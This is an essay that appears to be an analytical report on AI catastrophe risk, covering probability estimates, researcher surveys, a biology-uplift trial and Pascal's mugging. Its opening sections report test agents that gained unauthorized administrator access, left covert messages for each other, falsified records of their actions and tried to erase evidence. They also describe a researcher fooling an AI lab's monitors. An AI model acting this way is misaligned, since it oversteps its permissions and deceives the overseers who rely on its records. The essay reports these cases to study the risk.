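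The events before the attack are less comforting, because OpenAI noticed a problem and took steps to fix it, but the behaviour came back. In late June, agents in OpenAI's tests had already gained administrator access to an internal system and were leaving messages for each other on it. After an outage on July 4 prompted a security investigation, OpenAI paused some tests, worked on the flaw that had given the agents that access, and switched to a fresh copy of the system, which erased the messages. It restarted the tests on July 7, and by the next evening new agents were leaving each other messages again.

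Monitoring is one of the better defences now, because the most advanced models need to reason in writing to solve hard problems, and people or other software can read what they write. To test this, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the scheme almost at once, so METR thought it would be very hard for current models to do the same.

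The July agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and the attack still went ahead. Readable reasoning helps only if somebody acts on it in time. Some of the agents also learned to falsify the record of their own actions. About 7% of the records Wijk and colleagues examined contained false entries, all small and easy to spot. METR's June catalogue had no case of an agent successfully erasing evidence, and the July investigators found none. But agents were trying to, and the investigators couldn't be sure every attempt had failed.

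### From lost control to catastrophe

Nobody has direct evidence for the last step, from the abilities and tendencies of today's systems to loss of control. Bengio and colleagues conclude that there isn't enough evidence to determine whether, or how, this would happen. Some experts they cite find extinction plausible, while others think AI systems will never become capable enough to cause it, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first.

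The incidents of 2026 don't settle that disagreement, because people could step in after each of them. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two days, but an existential catastrophe would be permanent. For an incident like that to become an existential catastrophe, AI systems would have to stay ahead of everyone trying to stop them and do without the people who, as Richards and colleagues pointed out, supply their electricity and chips. Small accidents can tell us a lot about large ones when we know how the small ones grow. We know this about kitchen fires because investigators have seen many of them destroy houses, but no one has seen an incident with an escaped AI agent grow into a comparable disaster.

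The danger would also depend a good deal on where people put these systems. Bengio and colleagues identify three factors: how critical the surrounding system is, what resources the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. The same model could do much more damage running a cloud-computing platform than answering customers' questions. People can therefore limit the danger without knowing what a model's goals are. But competing companies have reasons to grant more access, and an agent often needs the access that makes it dangerous in order to be useful.

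There is now some evidence for loss of control. Agents have misread or ignored what their designers wanted, gained access without permission and carried on for days. There is no sign yet of an AI system with a lasting hostile aim, or of people permanently losing control. The incidents seen so far do make the later steps towards catastrophe somewhat more credible, since in 2023 a sceptic could reasonably doubt that even the early steps would happen.

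### Misuse and the biology trial

Misuse requires fewer steps, because a person supplies the harmful goal and AI only has to help. Bengio and colleagues report that, according to AI companies' own security analyses, criminals and groups with links to governments use AI in real cyberattacks. For biological weapons, there is no known attack to study, so the evidence is about whether AI could help. AI models outperform experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge, but these tests don't measure the ability to carry out an experiment.

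In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 trying to teach themselves tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half, chosen at random, had the leading AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. The models ran without the usual safety filters.

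Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used AI more did no better on the one task where Hong and colleagues could check this. Over the weeks, those with AI grew less convinced that it was helping.

This result counts against the idea that a chatbot in 2025 could turn almost anyone into a competent virologist. Experts and superforecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without, so they overestimated both how well novices would do and how much AI would help them. The trial is better evidence than a written test because participants had to get experiments to work in a lab.

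But the trial can't show that AI gave no help. With only nine successes, chance could easily hide a large effect. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. If AI had raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the increase.

Other results from the same trial suggest a modest benefit. In a task that involved keeping cells alive, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Combining all the tasks in one statistical model, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They designed that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

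The models are also out of date. They often gave participants wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology make far fewer such errors. Many participants used the models poorly, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to ask what had gone wrong. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

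The average novice may also be the wrong person to study. Someone with a few years of training might gain more from a model, because they are better able to notice when it is wrong and ask a better question. On the other hand, the participants were given a fully equipped laboratory and practised the tasks separately. A real attacker would have to obtain the equipment and materials and then make every stage work in sequence, and the trial didn't measure whether AI helps with that.

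## Whether the probability of an AI catastrophe can be estimated

In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that nobody knows how to estimate the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, but that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The same week Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance above 10%, as Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks the chance of extinction is about half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%, a figure he himself finds absurdly high. (Both estimates appear in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.)

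Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that inside a lab, a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. If that is all it means, a government has little reason to use 10% rather than 1% or 30%.

### Where a probability could come from

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasters can convince a sceptic only by appealing to past cases, a trusted theory, or their own judgement.

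An insurer estimates a driver's chance of a crash by counting past crashes among similar drivers, who form the reference class. Grouping drivers by city, age or type of car might change the estimate by 20% or so, a small enough difference for selling insurance. For AI, the choice of reference class largely determines the estimate. No past invention has wiped out humanity, so the risk looks tiny if AI is one more invention. It looks large if AI is more like the arrival of a cleverer species, because every other human species died out after ours spread across the world.

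Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no event is completely unique. No country had left the euro when Greece looked likely to in 2015, but forecasters could still compare a Greek exit with other failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties. Narayanan and Kapoor think the comparisons for AI extinction are far weaker, because forecasters can't use past extinctions or industrial accidents to judge whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The incidents of 2026 are precedents only for the early steps toward such a catastrophe.

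A good theory can let us estimate a probability without past cases. A fair die has six equally likely faces, so we know the chance of a six without rolling it. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level system would need by assuming that it must do as many calculations as a brain. That assumption is shaky, and even a correct estimate wouldn't show whether people could control the system.

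That leaves subjective probability, a number that expresses somebody's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". They also think the estimates are probably too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. This is plausible, but they deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might err in the other direction, on the grounds that those who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. For example, people whose careers depend on building AI have a motive to think it safe. Listing biases in only one direction can't show whether the average forecast is too high or too low.

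### Track records

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a forecaster's track record can't justify trusting their estimates for very unlikely events. For other events, we often trust a forecaster who has been right before, even one who can't explain how.

Forecasters F and G each give probabilities for a long list of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If an event has a one-in-a-million chance, F says one in a million and G says 1%, which is 10,000 times too high. F is the better forecaster, but how many predictions would each have to make for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better?

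The number of predictions F would need to score reliably better depends on the scoring rule. It is about a hundred million under the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Under the Brier rule, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), it is about a trillion.

The numbers are so large for these reasons:

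1. F and G follow different policies only for events with a true chance below 1%, which make up 1% of each list.
2. Even on those events, G's caution costs little. Averaged over the whole list, F's advantage per prediction is about 0.000025 points under the logarithmic rule and 0.0000003 under the Brier rule.
3. Luck moves the score on a single prediction by about 0.3 points.
4. Luck averages out slowly, since halving its effect takes four times as many predictions. Shrinking 0.3 to 0.000025 takes (0.3 ÷ 0.000025)² predictions, or about 144 million. The same sum for the Brier rule gives about a trillion.

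Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in concluding that a habit of overestimating rare events is "empirically undetectable", because their result depends on F and G predicting different events. If F and G predict the same events, they get identical scores on everything with a chance of 1% or more, so luck on those events doesn't affect the comparison. By a rough calculation, about a thousand events with a true chance below 1% would then be enough to tell them apart. G would expect ten of these to happen, but only about five would.

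Someone who tracked forecasts for long enough could find out who generally overestimates the probability of rare events. But nobody has a thousand events that resemble an AI catastrophe to test forecasters on, and someone who is good at predicting rare coups may be bad at predicting an AI catastrophe. If the catastrophe were extinction, nobody would be left to check the forecasts afterwards.

### The tournament of 2022

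In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the most elaborate attempt so far to estimate this probability. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together AI experts and superforecasters, who spent months making forecasts and trying to change each other's minds, with money for those who succeeded. Because forecasts for 2100 could not yet be checked, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. This method has worked well on some shorter-term questions, such as the effects of Covid-19 policies.

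These were the forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100:

| Group | A quarter gave this or less | Median | A quarter gave this or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The estimates of an expert near the top of the range and a superforecaster near the bottom differed by a factor of at least 100. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. A follow-up study found that many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview that went well beyond AI.

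Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found no special evidence or models, only the kind of speculation that anyone might engage in. Months of paid argument changed few people's minds, which strongly suggests that neither side had evidence the other found compelling. This doesn't show that every forecast was wrong, and it gives no reason to estimate the probability at zero.

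If they had to choose, Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters over the experts, because earlier research found that trained forecasters beat subject experts. But that research mostly concerned questions such as elections and wars, and they argue that skill at forecasting those doesn't carry over to AI extinction. The experts had chosen to work on AI. Neither group has a track record on this question, and all the forecasts are now four years old.

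### What AI researchers say

A newer and much larger set of estimates comes from AI Impacts, the group that published Hadshar's review of the evidence. It has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses (about 10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

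The main question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the 2023 survey.

Researchers' mean estimate rose by only about an eighth in a year, although the median doubled from 5% to 10%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can make that jump when only a few of them change their answers. Across three versions of the question in the new survey, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more. If a little over one respondent in a hundred had answered below 10% instead, the median would also have been below 10%.

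The low response rate matters more. Out of nearly 20,000 people invited, about 760 gave an answer of 10% or more. If non-respondents think the same way as respondents, half of the field sees at least a 10% chance of disaster. If only a quarter of non-respondents would have said 10% or more, the share for everyone invited falls to about 28%. We can't determine from the survey which is closer, because people who worry about AI and people who are excited about it may both be more willing to answer.

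Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' view that the 2023 survey leaned towards alarm, and notes that AI Impacts had received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risks seriously. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the surveys' methods. The new sample may also miss some of the best-informed people, because researchers at the leading AI companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list.

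### How the wording changes the answer

"Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" includes futures in which people survive, but people who repeat the number often leave that out. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), for example, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, described the median view as about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". The survey answer does not divide the 10% between extinction and disempowerment.

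Smaller changes of wording also affect the answers. In the 2023 survey, the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome ranged from 38% to 51.4% depending on how AI Impacts phrased the question, according to IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*. A different pair of questions in the 2024 survey produced a much larger gap. Researchers gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when AI Impacts asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, they answered 2098. Those two events ought to be close together, and AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap. Since researchers' answers about machine abilities are this inconsistent, their views about extinction are unlikely to be precise.

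People who report a forecast can also mistake what it measures. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of experts what share of the panel would later say that AI progress best matched a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute presented this figure as the probability of the scenario itself, when it was a forecast of the panel's later opinion, and that it later corrected the mistake.

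Several other polls have asked other groups about catastrophe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll at Harvard that used an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that Cybernews, a technology news site, polled 103 researchers in October 2026. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts.

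| Who answered | Outcome | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Audience at a Harvard event (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*) | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Median about 50% |
| 272 AI experts (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*) | A catastrophe by 2030, such as over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| 103 AI researchers (Alliancy) | An AI catastrophe this century | More than four in ten said at least 10% |
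| 50 Nordic researchers and experts (Omni) | Extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control by 2050 | From "low" to 60–80%; some declined to estimate |

The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, which probably explains much of the gap between them and the researchers. The 272 experts were judging a far milder outcome than the AI Impacts respondents, since one bad hurricane can cause $100 billion in losses. Their "over 10%" and the 10% from AI Impacts refer to different events over different periods, so the higher figure doesn't show that the 272 experts are more pessimistic.

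A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Portfolio reports that only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, and Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presents the result as very different from the headlines about doom. The result is compatible with the AI Impacts survey, because the 3% is a good measure of what is on researchers' minds but a poor measure of how likely they think extinction is. A researcher who thinks that fake videos are certain to do harm and that extinction has a 5% chance could reasonably name the videos. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI system with badly set goals.

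Asking language models for an estimate doesn't solve these problems. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models answered the AI Impacts question. The models had learned from human writing, which includes a great deal of argument about this probability, so their answers add little independent evidence.

### What the numbers are good for

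There is still a case for using numbers, because the alternative is words such as "unlikely" or "negligible", which people interpret differently. In one exercise, 23 NATO officers gave widely differing percentages for the same phrases, such as "probably" and "little chance". Narayanan and Kapoor use this kind of language themselves when they write that restricting AI development would be "likely to increase" the risk of extinction. This claim about probability would be easier to check if they said by how much.

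Stating estimates as numbers can also reveal contradictions that might otherwise go unnoticed. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in a million. They also think there is a 1% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down a country's power grid, and that such an attack would raise their estimate of catastrophe to 1 in 1,000. Those beliefs can't all be right, because a 1% chance of reaching 1 in 1,000 already comes to 1 in 100,000, ten times the original figure.

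Forecasts can be useful even when no past case fits well. In mid-December 2021, users of the forecasting website Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. By February 11 they had raised it to about 70%, while some commentators were still ruling out an invasion. Russia invaded on February 24. A forecast that is updated as news comes in can give a warning, even if nobody can prove that the first estimate of 34% was right.

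Still, the Ukraine forecasters could watch troops gather at the border, and they found out within weeks whether they were right. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have much less evidence to go on and may never learn anything from being wrong. The better comparison is with forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, which Narayanan and Kapoor support because people can check them. Forecasters who repeatedly misjudge AI progress are poor guides to what comes next.

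A numerical probability can be as vague as a word when other people interpret it. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor thought an optimist's figure should be about a thousand times lower.

The chance of catastrophe also depends on what people do about it. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives the example of an asteroid on course for Earth. If we were certain to deflect it, the chance of a collision would be close to zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the deflection for that reason. We can at least ask what would happen if we did nothing about an asteroid, whereas "doing nothing" about AI is hard to define because companies try to make their products controllable anyway. A forecaster may therefore say 1% because they expect a great deal of safety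 work, and a minister may then cite the 1% as a reason not to fund that work.

Probabilities can be useful here, contrary to the commenter's conclusion, but forecasters should estimate how a policy would change the risk. A minister considering a safety rule needs to know the chance of catastrophe with the rule and the chance without it. Those two estimates may be as shaky as any other, but the difference between them is at least relevant to the decision.

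### Why low estimates need support too

Unreliable forecasts don't justify acting as if the risk were close to zero, because a very low estimate is only as good as the argument behind it. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg put this point into a formula in 2010, in a paper that discussed fears that a particle collider might destroy the Earth:

*P*(disaster) = *P*(disaster if sound) × *P*(sound) + *P*(disaster if flawed) × *P*(flawed)

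Suppose a physicist's argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a million. If the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and disaster would then have a 1% chance, this gives:

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

The overall chance is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the physicist's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake in the argument. Lowering the physicist's figure to one in a billion would barely change the total. The physicist would do better to have other people check the argument.

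Luciano Floridi argues that true AI is "utterly implausible." A reader might be 95% sure that he is right, and put the chance of catastrophe at zero if he is and 2% if he isn't. The overall chance would then be 1 in 1,000. For it to be one in a million, the reader would have to be 99.995% sure that Floridi is right, and few arguments about the future of a technology justify that much confidence.

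The formula makes very high estimates of risk less extreme, as it does very low ones, because the argument behind either may be flawed. In a 2025 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, everyone dies. Someone might think extinction is 95% likely if this argument is sound and 5% likely if it is flawed. If they give it a 50% chance of being flawed, their overall estimate should be 50%.

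However, the formula doesn't provide the chance of a flaw, or the risk if there is one. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Nick Bostrom making a similar point about error and reply that no model can estimate the chance that the model itself is wrong. They are right, so the result in the AI case will still be a judgement. But someone who wants to treat the risk as one in a million needs a reason to think a mistake very unlikely, and this reply doesn't provide one.

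### Multiplying the steps

One way to make a judgement less mysterious is to break it into parts. In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith split one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans and acts strategically at a high level (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build and use it (80%).
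3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than systems that will but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power, and do enormous damage (65%).
5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the six gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to roughly 10%.

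Each number is still a guess, but a critic can say which one looks wrong. Someone who thinks companies will easily train AI not to seek power can lower the third step from 40% to 10% and get an overall probability of about 1.3%. Multiplying also guards against the mistake of thinking a detailed story is likely because each part of it seems likely. Six steps with an 80% chance each have only a 26% chance of all happening.

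Multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps can also make the estimate too low. People hesitate to call any step 99% likely, so each added step tends to lower the result. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%. A single series also leaves out other routes to catastrophe. Carlsmith's steps, for example, cover AI that seeks power but not a terrorist who uses AI to make a virus.

### When the steps are uncertain

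Carlsmith gave one number for each step, but he and everyone else are unsure of those numbers. In the contest essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the health economist Bates examined how this uncertainty affects the overall estimate. He asked 42 people interested in AI risk to give probabilities for a similar set of six steps, assuming human-level AI exists. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe.

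Bates then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half the results were below 3%, and about one in twenty were 50% or higher. The geometric mean, an average that gives less weight to a few very large values, was 1.6%. He concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, and that people who worry about AI have been overestimating it.

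A smaller example shows where the gap comes from. Suppose a catastrophe needs two steps. For each, you think the chance is either 90% or 10%, and you have no idea which. There are four equally likely combinations:

| Chance of one step | Chance of the other | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 81% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% |

In three of the four cases, the chance of catastrophe is 9% or less, because one low probability makes the product low even if another is high. The geometric mean of the four results is 9%, but the ordinary mean is 25% because the fourth result is 81%.

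An expected-value calculation has to use the mean probability, 25%. The same calculation applies to drawing one ball from an urn picked at random out of four, where each urn holds 100 balls and 81, 9, 9 and 1 of them are red. Your chance of red is 25%, because 100 of the 400 balls are red. If drawing red costs you $100, you lose $25 on average. An insurer that charged you $9 to cover that loss, because a typical urn has nine red balls, would lose an average of $16 per draw.

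So Bates's 1.6% is a reasonable description of a typical result, but for calculating expected deaths, the chance of catastrophe implied by his respondents' answers is 18.7%. Bates allows that people could dispute whether 1.6% represents fair betting odds. The distinction between a typical result and an expected value also weakens one of Narayanan and Kapoor's complaints. They point out that common scoring rules reward an uncertain forecaster for reporting the mean of a range when the median might better express their belief, but the mean is the right figure to report for a decision that rests on expected value.

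The 18.7% could be too low, because Bates's method treats the steps as unrelated. An AI system that is hard to train safely might also be hard to contain. In the two-step example, if the two chances are always both high or both low, the only possible results are 81% and 1%, and the mean rises from 25% to 41%. Bates warns that his method breaks down when the steps are linked. When he asked the same people for the overall risk directly, the average was 23.2%.

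It could also be far too high. An average of several people's estimates is the right probability only if each of them is equally likely to be right, and these 42 came from a community that worries about AI. Extreme estimates also have a large effect on the mean. If nine people say 1% and one says 90%, the mean is about 10%, and almost all of that comes from the tenth person, who may or may not know something the others don't.

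Bates's most useful suggestion still holds despite these doubts. If the risk is probably low but might be very high, it's worth spending money to find out which. His respondents disagreed a good deal about whether people could contain a misbehaving AI system before it grew powerful enough to take over. Self-described experts put the chance of a takeover at that step at 76% on average, compared with 57% for the whole group, and this gap accounts for most of the difference between the two groups' overall estimates. Tests such as METR's trial of Anthropic's monitors already provide some evidence on whether people could contain such a system.

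## Tiny probabilities and very large stakes

Multiplying a loss by its probability works the same way whether the probability is 3% or one in a quadrillion. If the loss is large enough, any probability above zero can seem worth acting on, but most people stop trusting the result when the probability gets small enough. Some critics think the case for worrying about an AI catastrophe relies on probabilities that small.

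### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) describes a mugger who has forgotten his gun. His victim, Pascal, always picks the option with the highest expected value and measures value in happy days of life, with no upper limit. The mugger asks for the 10 livres in Pascal's wallet and promises to bring back ten times as much tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance of that at 1 in 1,000 and refuses. He also refuses an offer of 2,000 times the money, because he thinks the mugger is much less likely to bring him 20,000 livres than 100.

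The mugger then claims to have magic powers. He asks Pascal how likely it is that he has them and would use them to keep any promise, however generous. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion (10^16). The 10 livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) extra happy days. The expected gain is 10^18 ÷ 10^16, or 100 days, and Pascal would give up only one. He can't find a flaw in the arithmetic and hands over his wallet.

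Pascal earlier dropped a good defence. A bigger promise never makes the deal better if the chance of payment falls to a tenth or less each time the promise grows tenfold. Baumann (2009) points out in *Counting on numbers* that the mugger gets round this reasoning, without objecting to it, by asking for the probability that he can keep *any* promise. Once Pascal has given a single figure for all promises, the mugger can name a prize big enough to make up for the low odds. To be safe, Pascal would have to be completely certain that nobody has such powers.

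Philosophers call the view behind Pascal's choice fanaticism. It holds that for any probability above zero, however tiny, and any certain benefit, however large, some prize is big enough to make the tiny chance of it better than the certain benefit. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2022) describes a donor choosing between two charities for a $2,000 gift. One would buy bed nets and certainly save a life. The other researches an exotic way of running minds in the far future, and there is a 1 in 10^100 chance that the donation would lead to infinitely many blissful lives. Expected value favours the research. Most people find that choice absurd, but Wilkinson thinks the alternatives to fanaticism are worse.

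### What it costs to reject fanaticism

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. This seems a good trade. He then keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is less than 1 in 10^21, and its owner dies that night.

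Each swap looked like an improvement, yet the last ticket looks far worse than the first. There are only three ways out:

- Accept that the last ticket really is better. Beckstead and Thomas call this "reckless", and it is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- Refuse one of the swaps, even though it lowers the chance by only a thousandth and the prize could be as large as you like. They call this "timid".
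- Deny that if B is better than A and C is better than B, then C must be better than A.

The usual way to justify timidity is to put a ceiling on how good things can get, so that near the ceiling a bigger prize adds almost nothing. This has odd consequences. Suppose 10 billion happy years are very close to the ceiling, and you must choose between two bets on a coin toss. One gives you 10 billion happy years for heads and an hour of misery for tails. The other gives you 10^80 happy years for heads and an hour and one second of misery for tails. With the ceiling, the extra second of misery can outweigh all the extra happy years, making the first bet better.

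Putting a ceiling on the value of the whole world also makes the right choice depend on things nobody can affect. If enough wonderful lives were lived long ago in remote galaxies, the world's value is already near the ceiling, and ending extreme poverty on Earth would add almost nothing to it. Wilkinson similarly objects that a donor shouldn't have to study how well the ancient Egyptians lived before deciding whom to help.

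Recklessness has its own problems. Imagine a game with a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of winning 4, a 1/8 chance of winning 8, and so on forever. Each possible prize adds one unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Someone who maximises expected value with no upper limit on value would therefore give back any prize they won to play again. Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless people must also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any guaranteed finite reward.

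Wilkinson argues that we shouldn't put much trust in our dislike of fanaticism, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in a million chance. That is a good reason to distrust a gut feeling about one chance in 10^100, but it doesn't show that the feeling is wrong, and the reckless conclusions above are still hard to accept on reflection. For people who dislike both views, *Against Anti-Fanaticism* recommends a middle position, in which an agent may have no settled preference between the tiny chance and the sure thing. This avoids the worst results of either view, but it sometimes gives no advice.

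### Ignoring tiny chances

Many people would rather ignore any chance below some threshold. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter in 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has defended it recently. One of Monton's arguments is that we only live once. Someone who could take the same long shot a vast number of times would eventually win, and their average result would approach the expected value, but nobody lives long enough to do that with Pascal's deal. Wilkinson replies that this argument works better for selfish choices than for moral ones. So many people make decisions that affect how well the world goes that a policy of taking good long shots can benefit the world even if nearly everyone who follows it fails.

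It's also hard to choose a threshold. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a forum post, suggests as a first attempt that we ignore anything we expect to happen less than once in a lifetime of similar choices. We would then turn down Pascal's deal, but we would also have no reason to wear seat belts, since most people can expect fewer than one serious crash. Human extinction can happen only once, so by this rule we would ignore even a 90% chance of it.

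A deeper problem with any such threshold is that we can divide a large risk into parts that each fall below it. Suppose we ignore chances below 1 in 10,000, and AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, which is 100 times the threshold. If the catastrophe could happen in 200 different ways, each with a chance of 1 in 20,000, we would ignore every one of them, and so ignore the whole 1%. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects that such a rule makes our choices depend on how we describe the world. It also makes us indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one if both fall below the threshold.

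We could avoid this by grouping outcomes according to how bad they are. Beckstead and Thomas call this version tail discounting. We ignore an outcome (except to break ties) only if the total chance of anything at least that bad is below the threshold, and we treat very good outcomes in the same way. All 200 catastrophes then count together, so we don't ignore the 1% chance. But the rule still gives strange results near the threshold. We would have to prefer a chance just above it of creating one good life to a chance just below it of creating 10^80 such lives, even if the two chances differed by a trillionth of a per cent. The rule can also favour long shots, since a chance slightly above the threshold can outweigh any guaranteed benefit if the prize is big enough.

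Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that every precise version of the rule either gives fanatical verdicts of its own or produces circular preferences, in which A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. Letting the threshold vary with the situation doesn't help. A threshold is still sensible as a rough way to save time, because nobody can investigate every one-in-a-quadrillion story, and people who tell such stories are often trying to get money.

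### Whether AI is a case of this

Price considers Pascal's mugging as an objection to his principle that worse dangers deserve attention at lower probabilities. He calls it a reasonable point but thinks it isn't relevant to AI, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". The forecasts support him, since the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction at 0.38%, about 38 trillion times the probability Pascal gave to the mugger keeping his promise.

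But this answer is incomplete, because nobody can remove the whole risk. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 3%, and one research programme would lower it by 1 in 10 million, from 3% to 2.99999%. If we ignore probabilities below 1 in 10,000, the risk is 300 times the threshold, but the programme's effect is only a thousandth of it. We would therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on whether we applied the threshold to the whole risk or to the programme's effect.

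Comparing the threshold with the programme's effect brings back the problem of dividing things up. If 100,000 programmes each had the same effect and the effects added up, together they would lower the risk by one percentage point, saving 82 million expected lives. Someone who rejected each programme because its effect was too small to count would lose that entire benefit. It makes more sense to apply the threshold to the total chance of catastrophe under each choice. That chance is far above the threshold with or without the programme, so we should count the catastrophe in both cases and credit the programme with the difference.

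Many ordinary choices have this structure. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* compares work on such risks to voting, which few people would consider a case of Pascal's mugging even though a single vote almost never decides the result. If a vote had a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and the better government would be worth $100 to each of 100 million people, the vote would be worth $1,000 in expectation.

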